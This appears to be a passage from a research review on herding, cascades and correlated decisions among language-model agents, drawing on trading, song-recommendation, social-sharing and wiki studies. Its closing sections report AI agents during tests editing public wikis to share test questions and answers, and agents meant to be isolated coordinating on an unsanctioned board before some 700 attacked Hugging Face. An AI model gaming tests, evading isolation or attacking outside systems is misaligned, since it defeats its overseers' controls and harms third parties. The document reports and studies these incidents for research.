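Correlated errors also change how long agents should wait. In the example with two agents and two days, an agent learns less from its peer's deletion if the peer's inspection may only repeat its own. The value of following a deletion, which was 0.31p before the delay multiplier, becomes (0.31 − 0.21c)p, where p is again the probability that a peer with a favourable inspection deletes today. The agents are indifferent between acting and waiting when

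0.9 × (0.31 − 0.21c)p = 0.10.

| Error correlation c | Chance of deleting today after a favourable inspection | Chance that both have favourable inspections and both wait, if the rule is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

When c is above about 0.95, waiting is never worthwhile. Perfect copies learn nothing from watching each other, so both should act immediately. A shared training origin therefore weakens the bias towards inaction if the agents know how alike they are.

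Agents that overestimate their peers' independence wait too long. Suppose c is 0.7 but both agents believe it is 0, so each deletes today with a probability of 36% after a favourable inspection. If the rule is sound, the chance that both agents have favourable inspections and both wait is 26%, compared with 6% if they knew the true value of c.

They also misinterpret the inaction that follows. Each lowers its belief to 0.662, just below the threshold, so it never deletes. The correct belief is 0.687, which is high enough to justify deleting. On average, the agents earn 0.035, less than the 0.05 they would earn if neither could see the other.

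### When copies make the same random choice

The waiting equilibrium relies on each agent deciding partly at random, independently of the others. Copies might all make the same "random" choice, so that either every agent with a favourable inspection acts today or none does.

In the fleet of a hundred with independent inspections, there was a 73% chance that nobody would delete on the first day when the rule was sound. That chance rises above 99% if all the agents with favourable inspections make the same random choice. When they do delete, about 70 agents act at once if the rule is sound, or about 30 if it is mistaken, and none of them has learned anything from the others. An agent that knew about the shared choice would have no reason to wait, because it would never see a peer go first.

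Recent models sometimes choose in unison like this. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four and had each decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if about a third of its members took part. When all four received the same random identifier, 91% of groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently at the same rates, about 20% of groups would have been unanimous.

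The agents based their decisions on the identifier, usually taking part if it was below a third of its largest possible value. Each agent therefore took part about as often as it should, and testing one agent alone would have revealed nothing wrong. But because all four applied the rule to the same number, the groups did worse than if nobody had ever taken part.

Running the same model was not enough to make agents act in unison. Without an identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol agents with identical prompts were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. Groups that mix models might also act in unison, since GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice on more than 90% of identifiers when the target was a third or less, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test a mixed group. When agents with a shared identifier were told to choose at random and independently, unanimity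 fell, but 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

A storage fleet could easily have such an input, for example if every agent receives the same ticket number for the clean-up task.

### Groups that are too cautious and then rush

A related experiment produced both excessive caution and a rush. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), each of 16 agents had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. Server B could complete only two jobs per round.

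In one test, 12 agents competed for two places at B while A had room for six. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents made 1,152 decisions without being told that A might recover, and none chose A. With all 12 agents choosing B, each had only a one in six chance of success, so an agent would have risked little by trying A. When the prompt explained how A could recover and the status report included more detail, 99% of the Haiku agents chose A at once, more than it could serve.

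In another test, the nine agents saw a record of one successful request to A. GPT-6.1 Sol and Haiku sent all nine jobs to A. Six succeeded, and B's two places went unused. If each agent had chosen A independently with the best possible probability, 7.4 jobs would have succeeded on average.

Giving each GPT-6.1 Sol agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25. Giving the whole group the same number lowered it to 5.1. Haiku agents kept choosing A regardless of the numbers.

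No agent in these tests could see what the others were choosing, so neither the caution nor the rush was a cascade. The agents had the same model and information, and they responded alike. Matching choices reduced payoffs here because of crowding, whereas in the storage fleet one agent's deletion doesn't reduce another's payoff. But the storage fleet does need one agent to go first, and if every agent reads an outdated notice the same way, none may be willing to.

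When agents compete, this similarity can put even better models at a disadvantage. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and rewarded those on the less popular side. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent did slightly better than the ten others, which ran a weaker Gemini model. When six of the 11 ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, those six did worse than the other five. The six agents' choices had a correlation of about 0.25, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. This was a small pilot, with at most three runs of each arrangement.

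Small changes in how information is presented can also determine whether copies of a model synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read a description of the others' positions and chose whether to move forward, move back or stay. GPT populations synchronized when the description was a numerical summary but not when it was a histogram. Claude populations did the opposite when the agents influenced one another more strongly. The format of a log may therefore affect a fleet's behaviour, and the effect may not carry over to another model.

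### Acting alike without watching one another

Shared inputs can make agents act alike even when they have no log of each other's actions to read. Song tested this in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* with trading agents that looked up documents before each decision. The agents could not communicate, and all had the same market data and risk limits. Song varied only the share of documents they had in common. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, but their average profits did not consistently improve.

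Song calls the result herding, but no agent reacted to another, so it is clustering in the sense used earlier. The study measured correlation between actions rather than between errors, and agents that all respond correctly to the same news will also act alike.

Ross and colleagues show that the effect of shared information depends heavily on whether it is right. They simulated a market in which language-model agents traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. When the language-model agents were given an accurate estimate of the asset's value and mixed commentary, every order they placed moved the price towards that value. In another version, every agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments and only language-model agents trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions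 to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly reflects obedience to those instructions.

It can be hard to tell from the outcome whether agents have followed one another. If the rule is mistaken and the storage agents inspect independently, the chance that all hundred delete their volumes rises from practically zero to 9% when everyone can read a shared log. If there is a 0.7 probability that one reading determines all the inspections, the chance is 21% without a log and only 24% with one. An engineer who found all hundred volumes deleted would have strong evidence of herding in the first case but very little in the second.

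### When likeness helps

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and about 300 people open-ended questions such as "name any city". Some participants had no reason to match anyone, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, and others for giving a different one. Each model's partner was a copy of itself.

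| How often two partners gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The models adjusted their choices to the rewards, so their similarity was partly strategic. They were much better than people at choosing the same answer but much worse at choosing different ones, even though their written reasoning often described the right strategy. Pairing different models reduced agreement in all three cases. More random sampling also reduced agreement, which helped when partners had to differ and hurt when they had to match.

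Copies can also cooperate in a way that strangers can't, because an agent that knows its partner reasons exactly as it does can predict the partner's choice from its own. This idea is called superrationality. In the two-agent waiting example, suppose the agents' inspections and random choices are independent, and each agent assumes its copy will choose the same probability of deleting today. Each should then choose the probability that is best for both, which is 68% instead of the 36% found earlier. This raises their average payoff from 0.05 to 0.064. The match with the earlier 68% for c = 0.7 is a coincidence. The agents would then take account of the information externality without being told to.

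Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models for this kind of reasoning. They told each model that the other players were running the same model, then had the copies play one round of various games without communicating. A score of 0 meant the copies did only as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy, and 1 meant they reached the best possible joint result. Most models scored above 0 in games where the players' interests aligned. Many also did in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

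The smaller open models did much worse in games that required the two copies to choose differently, and several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in most of the two-player games, including those that required different choices. The researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. If the models could see those labels, the stronger ones may have used them to take different roles.

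It is less clear that this would help a large fleet. The open models were the only ones that Sinishaw and colleagues tested in teams, and most of them scored below 0 in nearly every game once there were three actions to choose from. Knowing that a partner is a copy may not matter much either. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, the models wrote about the partner differently but made much the same choices.

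## What experiments with language-model agents show

Cascade theory predicts how agents act when they weigh their own evidence against what others have done. Testing it fully on language models would require a correct answer, private signals, a choice that the agent cannot undo, and the option to wait and watch. Most experiments have only some of these features. Their results differ sharply on how readily models herd, and much of the variation seems to come from differences between the tasks.

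### Trading on a private signal

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve System repeated an earlier trading experiment with AI agents in place of people. The original, published by Cipriani and Guarino in 2009, used 32 finance professionals in London. Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that is correct with probability 0.7, as in the storage example. Traders act once each, in random order, and can buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee's agents ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B or Amazon's Nova Pro.

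In every trading period, the agents said what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Researchers can tell directly from the two answers whether an agent is in a cascade, which they can't do from a log of actions.

Traders always did best to follow their own signals when the price adjusted fully to trades. When it adjusted slowly, because the market maker doubted that anyone had private information, copying earlier trades was sometimes more profitable.

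| Decision | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Buy on a bad signal, sell on a good one | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

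The models relied on their own signals more than the professionals did. When they did fall into a cascade, they always traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee found in the written reasoning that the agents did this because they ignored the information in the price. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, and an agent with a bad signal still bought because it valued the asset at 30. That would be the right value given only a bad signal, but the signal and the information in the price together implied a value of about 7.

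The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. In an update of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that when the price adjusted fully, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%. When the wording made red a good signal and green a bad one, a quarter of all decisions were the wrong way round, all of them made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 began to herd, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved as before.

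### Why ignoring peers can be a mistake

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but it isn't always the most profitable choice. In an example from the 2026 update, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the slow-moving price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it planned to buy in the first case and sell in the second. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases.

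In a third version, the closest match to the original storage example, the price stays at 50 whatever anyone does. Herding is then the best choice once the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two. This was the case in about a third of the decisions, yet the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. After two purchases, a trader with a bad signal can expect to gain 20 by buying, but the models sold, at an expected loss of 20.

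Hansen and Lee told the models to care about profit by giving them the role of a professional trader, an automated adviser or a perfectly rational economic agent, but they mostly traded as before. They herded only when the prompt stated that herding was the best choice. With that prompt and a slow-moving price, they herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82%, and their average expected payoff roughly quadrupled. This tests whether models take advice about herding, so it doesn't show whether they can work out for themselves when to herd.

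*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker, which found that people in cascade experiments also follow their private information more often than is best for them. The finance professionals herded profitably in 4% of decisions when the price moved slowly, though they could have done so in 40%. The models overused their private information even more than people did.

In the storage fleet, agents like these would never start a cascade, because each would act on its own inspection and gain nothing from the log. But the log would be unusually informative, since every entry would reveal the result of an inspection. An agent that read it correctly would do as well as if it had all the earlier inspection reports.

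Another experiment suggests that models can fail to benefit from peers even when they are able to learn from them. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) adapts a tournament in which players repeatedly choose among options with different rewards and can learn from their own trials or from other players. A simple program with no language model could benefit from watching others. With the same amount of computing, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B did no better with peers than alone, and GPT-OSS-20B did clearly worse. The tournament has a best option and each agent gathers its own evidence, but no choice is final.

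Agents seem to find it even harder to learn from what others have not done. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), simulated shoppers could see how long they would have to wait for a product whose quality they didn't know. If some other shoppers know the quality, a long queue suggests that the product is good and a short one suggests that it is bad. Some models partly understood what a long queue meant but treated a short one simply as a chance to buy without a long wait. A storage agent that made the same mistake with an empty log would miss the warning that other agents may have chosen not to act.

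### Weighing stated evidence in medicine, law and investment

Whereas Hansen and Lee's agents either used the earlier trades or ignored them, *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* measures how much weight models give to their private evidence and to others' decisions. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, played a doctor, a lawyer and an investment analyst. In each trial, a model had one private clue, such as a symptom, and saw the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how reliable the clue and each adviser were, and within each task they were all equally reliable.

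The researchers used the models' choices and stated confidence to estimate a weight for each source. A weight of 1 means the model uses the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The weight multiplies the log odds, so it can be converted into the reliability that the model in effect assumes.

| Task | Stated reliability | Weight on own clue (reliability assumed) | Weight on each adviser (reliability assumed) | Sided with own clue when the evidence cancelled out |
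|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 (60%) | 0.66 (61%) | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 (54%) | 1.55 (58%) | 40% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 (67%) | 0.71 (65%) | 61% |

The legal result is the study's main evidence that the models conformed more than was justified, but the effect is smaller than the weight of 1.55 suggests. The models treated advisers who were right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. The difference matters very little unless the evidence is evenly balanced. The effect was the same whether the advisers were people or AI systems.

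The study concludes that uncertainty makes models more likely to follow the crowd. This may be right, but each level of evidence reliability was tested in only one story, so something about legal cases, rather than the weaker evidence, could have produced the difference.

The investment task has the same signal precision as the storage example, so its weights can be applied there. Suppose the storage agents use these weights and count each log entry as one piece of evidence. An agent that has an unfavourable inspection and sees two deletions then has a belief of 0.62 instead of 0.70, so it does not delete. A cascade of deleting needs a lead of three deletions instead of two, but one refusal at the start still stops the whole fleet from deleting.

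| How storage agents weigh the evidence | Wrongly refrain if the rule is sound | Wrongly delete if it is mistaken | Average payoff of a late agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own inspection only | 30% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Bayes' rule | 38% | 11% | 0.20 |
| Weights from the investment task | 41% | 5% | 0.25 |

The fleet does better when its agents give slightly too much weight to their own evidence, because their actions then reveal what they found for longer. An agent that declines to delete after two others have deleted gives up a small expected gain, and the agents after it benefit. But if the weight on an agent's own inspection fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81, a favourable inspection would no longer justify deleting, and no agent would ever be the first to delete.

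The medical, legal and investment tasks have a most likely answer and real private signals. However, the researchers supplied the advisers' decisions, so one model's mistake could not spread to the next. No decision was irreversible, and the models had nothing to gain by waiting.

### When an agent has only its own knowledge

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied agents whose private evidence is the model's own knowledge, which is vaguer and more common outside a laboratory than evidence known to be right exactly 70% of the time. They gave GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions, some factual and some about opinions, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. Then they showed it another agent's answer and measured the flip rate, which is how often it changed its own answer.

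The model switched to the other agent's answer 48% of the time when it had ranked that answer second, and 29% of the time when it had ranked it last. It switched more often when it was less sure of its own answer and when it found the alternative more plausible, which is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. But switching to the second-ranked answer made the model less accurate on factual questions, so it trusted the other agent too much. Cho and colleagues call the model's own estimate of the alternative its "perceived confidence" in the other agent, though that agent expressed no confidence.

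The flip rate also depended on how the researchers presented the peers' answers. When shown counts or percentages, the model mostly kept its answer if more peers agreed with it than disagreed. When shown a list of individual answers, it resisted switching once three or more peers agreed with it, almost regardless of how many disagreed. It switched more often when the disagreeing answers came first, although the information was the same.

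In a further test, five agents answered and then revised their answers after seeing those of the other four. Cho and colleagues combined the features that had encouraged switching: peers with graduate degrees, reasons for each answer, and disagreeing answers shown first. They compared this combination with one that discouraged switching.

| Presentation | Agents that switched | Groups that agreed unanimously | Groups unanimous and correct |
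|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages switching | 36% | 69% | 16% |
| Random format and order | 55% | 56% | 18% |
| Encourages switching | 63% | 54% | 29% |

More switching was associated with better answers here, but not because the groups agreed more often. About 54% of unanimous groups were right when the presentation encouraged switching, compared with 23% when it discouraged it. The most likely explanation is that only the presentation that encouraged switching included reasons, so agents could judge their peers' evidence and not just their conclusions. Instructions to be agreeable or stubborn had almost no effect. On factual questions, agents switched 55% of the time under either instruction.

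These results come mainly from one small model from 2024, and for the five-agent test the researchers selected questions on which the model was unsure. Later studies cover many more models, and Hashemi and colleagues review several of them. In one, by Qu and colleagues, wrong peers did more harm than correct peers did good. In another, Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that most ways of making a model less likely to follow wrong peers also made it less likely to follow correct ones.

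### Songs and running totals

A test with prepared answers can show that a model follows others, but not what happens when later agents see its choice and respond to it. Hashemi and colleagues built this feedback into their song experiment, modelled on Music Lab, a 2006 study of people choosing music online. For each of 13 models, they created 17 separate populations, called worlds. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's choices. In the other 16, each with 720 agents, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of those worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight put the most recommended songs first.

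Each agent had a different persona, with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It read 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The totals could therefore influence both which lyrics it chose to read and how it judged them.

To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations, pᵢ, with its share in the world without totals, sᵢ:

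divergence = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/sᵢ).

Divergence is zero if the totals don't affect recommendations, and it grows as recommendations move away from what agents would have chosen alone. All 13 models diverged significantly. Their average divergence was about nine times the level among people in Music Lab when songs were in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far.

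Early choices had a lasting effect, as cascade theory predicts. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the other 690 better than the songs' independent appeal did. This held for all 13 models when popular songs came first and for 12 of them when the order was random.

Among people, the effect of early choices faded. Popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among models, it sometimes moved closer and sometimes further away, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. Hashemi and colleagues note that the effect might still have faded in longer runs.

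The comparison with people is loose because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The models also had to choose what to read from titles alone. It is hard to judge a song by its title, so the totals may have been the most useful evidence available, and following them was not necessarily a mistake. These were also not strict cascades, in which agents stop using their own judgement, because the more appealing songs still tended to get more recommendations in every population.

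*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a similar experiment that varies the number of likes on items in a simulated news feed separately from their position. It warns that an attacker could use these influences to steer a population of agents.

### Whether more capable models herd less

Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when the order was random, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. The five models that reason before answering also tended to score highest, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. Populations of less susceptible models were no more reliable at correcting themselves.

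*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports results for groups of agents that assess applications one after another. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper interprets this as later agents repeating the first agent's decision.

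Near-total agreement is weak evidence of a cascade, because large models might have reached the same decisions independently. More capable models tend to make the same mistakes (see the previous section), and an agent is unlikely to correct an error that it would have made itself. Hashemi and colleagues address this problem by also testing each model without social information. Their evidence that capable models follow totals less is therefore stronger, but it comes from a task about taste, so it doesn't show that capable models would correct a peer's factual error.

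### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If a model's response to its peers is stable, testing one agent could reveal how a whole population will behave. Baumann and Starnini tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026). They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it.

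They then ran cascades in simulated networks of 1,000 agents. A few agents shared the post at the start, and an agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared. Its probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

The measurements, combined with this formula and a standard theory of cascades, closely predicted how far posts travelled and how many initial sharers it took to reach most of the network.

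The prediction failed if it ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when two of its ten contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Sharing in the second case could be sensible if the other 80 contacts had not yet seen the post, but much less so if they had seen it and declined. The post's content also mattered. When one of three contacts had shared, the agent shared a post in favour of gun rights 82% of the time and each of the three other posts at most 23% of the time.

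The formula implies that an agent becomes more likely to take an irreversible action the more often it reconsiders. Suppose an agent reconsiders a deletion each time a new one appears in the log, and has a 10% chance of going ahead each time. After ten entries, the chance that it has deleted is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It can refuse nine times and still delete on the tenth, and it can't undo the deletion. An agent that remembered its earlier refusals might be more consistent, but Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory.

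The lack of memory also makes the prediction's success less surprising, because an agent that sees only m, k and the post can respond to nothing else. The experiment had no correct answer and no private signals. The agents' instructions were to maximize engagement, which could itself be a reason to share what others were sharing. Sharing was final, and agents that declined got further chances to share, but they didn't choose to wait in order to learn more.

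### Final choices and the option to wait

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents will wait. It adapts the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a bigger reward. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided every simulated minute whether to eat. Eating earned 1 point and ended the agent's part in the game, while waiting about 20 minutes earned 2. Only some agents could see what the others in their group had done.

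Across 19,200 runs, 24% of agents ate early, about half of them at the first opportunity. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 22% lower for agents that could not see their peers. Models of strategic delay predict the opposite, because they assume that others' actions contain information, which gives agents that can watch others more reason to wait. Here every agent knew both rewards, so a peer's decision to eat gave it no reason to do the same, and the extra eating looks like imitation.

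Even that effect depended heavily on the agents' assigned roles, many of which involved acting as a child or craving sweets. When agents had no assigned age or level of craving, almost all of them waited to the end, and seeing peers made less difference. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding increased the odds of eating by 42%.

In other experiments, agents act or delay for different reasons. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), language-model depositors decided whether to withdraw their money from a failing bank. About 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, against 35% of insured ones. Withdrawals can make a bank fail, so a depositor has reason to follow others even if their withdrawals reveal nothing new about the bank. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents read one another's comments and then approve a proposal, block it or defer it for review. An agent that defers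 is requesting more scrutiny rather than letting another agent take the risk.

### Why the results differ

Hansen and Lee's agents almost never followed the crowd, while Hashemi and colleagues' agents followed it more than people do. Differences between the models don't explain this contrast well. Hansen and Lee's models were older and generally weaker, but in the song experiment the weaker models herded most. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were also tested in both the song experiment and the investment task. The nine models in the investment task gave their own evidence more weight than an adviser's, with no detectable differences between models in this respect.

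Prices are only part of the explanation. A price that already reflects earlier trades removes the profit from copying them, which song totals don't do. But Hansen and Lee's agents ignored one another even when the price was fixed and copying would have been profitable.

The form of the evidence probably matters more. Hansen and Lee's agents were given a number to calculate with, "correct with probability 0.7", and in nearly two-thirds of their decisions they worked out the asset's value from that number alone. They would have had to infer how strong the evidence from an earlier trade was. In the medical, legal and investment tasks, the models were told how reliable the advisers were, and they used the advisers' decisions. In the song experiment, by contrast, the totals were exact and the agents' own evidence was vague. Models may give the most weight to the most precise information in the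 prompt. No study has tested this directly by changing only the form of the evidence.

The questions differed too. Hansen and Lee used a single prompt to ask each agent how it would respond to a good signal and to a bad one, which may have encouraged two different answers. In the song experiment, each agent had to make a recommendation, and it could reasonably take popularity as a sign of what other listeners would like.

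Results from simulated markets are similarly mixed. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave half of the agents in a stock simulation a tendency to herd. Qwen agents with this tendency switched to the majority's trading style on weaker evidence, but it hardly affected the other models. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another simulation in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 agents and produced bubbles. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

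The table compares the main experiments with what a full test of the theory would need.

| Experiment | Correct answer | Private signals | Final choice | Option to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Yes | Yes, 70% reliable | Yes, within a round | No |
| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | Yes | Yes, 55% to 70% reliable | No | No |
| Cho and colleagues | For factual questions | Only the model's own knowledge | No | No |
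| Hashemi and colleagues | No | No, only personal tastes | Yes, but with nothing at stake | No |
| Baumann and Starnini | No | No | Yes | Repeated chances, but no reason to wait |
| Manakina and colleagues | Yes, waiting pays more | No | Yes | Yes |

A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment on language models that combines all four features. The storage example with two agents and two days would be simple to run. After a favourable inspection, agents in the waiting equilibrium delete on the first day 36% of the time. Agents that reasoned like most of Hansen and Lee's agents would see no value in watching a peer, so after the same inspection they would always delete on the first day.

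## What records of real agent populations show

Researchers control what each agent can see in an experiment, but outside the laboratory usually nobody records it, so it is hard to tell whether agents copied one another. Two incidents from 2026 left unusually full records. Both involved OpenAI agents that found unplanned ways to communicate while taking tests. The agents were not working for customers, but no researcher designed their interaction.

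### Agents on the public wikis

Between 24 May and 22 June, agents working on timed questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis. Each question needed a number from a public statistics site, and each agent got five or six variations of the question, usually with breaks of ten to ninety minutes between them. Agents posted their questions and answers so that others with the same task could prepare. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), investigators could not determine whether the tasks were for training or evaluation.

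De Marzo and colleagues concentrated on the 1,201 usernames under which agents had written at least once on a page about a test question, which accounted for 5,929 edits. An agent could change its username, so the number of agents is uncertain. The wikis had no complete index of pages, so a newcomer could find a page only by guessing its name or looking at the list of recent edits.

When agents added to an existing page for the first time, 89% of the time they chose one that appeared among the last 100 edits. A page's chance of being chosen rose almost in proportion to its share of those edits (the slope was 0.87, where 1 is exact proportionality). A page with a fifth of the recent edits attracted about a fifth of the choices.

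A page's visibility affected whether agents chose it much more than its popularity did. Pages with many recent edits usually also have many previous authors, but not always, because old edits drop off the list. Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, those with ten recent edits were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, having a few previous authors made a page about 2.3 times as likely to be chosen, but having more, up to fifty, made no further difference.

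De Marzo and colleagues then built a simple model of how agents chose pages. Each time a simulated agent needs a new page, it creates one with probability 0.26, the rate in the record. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page, which puts the page back at the top of the list. The creation probability was the only parameter needed to reproduce how unevenly agents spread across pages. About 2.8% of the model's pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% in the record.

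Agents with the same question often arrived at about the same time, so some probably chose a busy page because it covered their question. The fit therefore does not prove that agents ignored what a page was about.

Usernames followed a similar pattern. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it. The 30 most recent names predicted a newcomer's choice much better than the 30 before them, with coefficients of 0.83 and 0.19. In a second model, agents copy each part of a name from a recent one 93% of the time and otherwise invent it. This model produced 252 different parts, compared with 256 in the record, but the match is weak evidence because the researchers chose the 93% partly to produce it. Agents may also have chosen some of the same names for a shared reason instead of copying each other. For example, "OECD" became popular on 20 June, but the OECD was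 a source of test questions.

Wording provides better evidence of copying. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. The chance that an agent used a form again rose with that form's share of the uses already on the page. The slope was 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms. They modelled the choice between forms A and B as

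probability of writing A = a + (1 − a − b) × (A's share on the page),

where a is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and b is the chance of the reverse. These two numbers represent the agents' own habits. They add up to 0.09 on average for coined terms and 0.28 for typographic habits. The model therefore has two fitted parameters for each pair, although the paper describes all three of its models as having one.

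Wording tended to be consistent within each page but to vary between pages, whereas shared habits alone would have made all the pages much the same. When the majority form on the page conflicted with the majority among recent uses elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. The wiki's logs do not record what agents read, so this is evidence about what wording was available to them, not about what they noticed.

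### Why copying in proportion is not a cascade

Suppose a storage agent sees a deletion, a refusal, another deletion, another refusal and then six deletions. An agent that applies Bayes' rule is in a cascade, so it deletes regardless of what it finds on its own volume. An agent that copies in proportion deletes with 80% probability, because eight of the ten visible actions are deletions. The wiki agents' habits also still had some effect even when every example on the page showed the opposite behavior.

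The two kinds of agent also differ in what they gain from the log. Suppose the first few storage agents rely on their own inspections, and each later agent repeats an entry picked at random from the log. Every later action then traces back to one early agent's inspection, so it is right 70% of the time and earns 0.05 on average, the same as if the agent had worked alone. Copying in proportion therefore makes the agents more likely to be wrong together without making any of them more accurate. By contrast, an agent late in the original fixed-order fleet earns 0.20, because a cascade of deleting requires a lead of two deletions.

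An agent that treats its peers' choices as evidence should care how many different agents made them. Additional authors hardly mattered, which suggests that the wiki agents were mostly responding to whatever they happened to see. That would be reasonable when choosing a username, which has no right answer, but much less so when deciding whether to delete something.

The averages don't show how each agent decided. They would form the same straight line if each agent switched at a fixed threshold and those thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

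### Why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

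Participation rose suddenly from about 20% of agents on the board to more than 90% once one agent confirmed another's discovery. Wijk and colleagues base the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of those took part only briefly.

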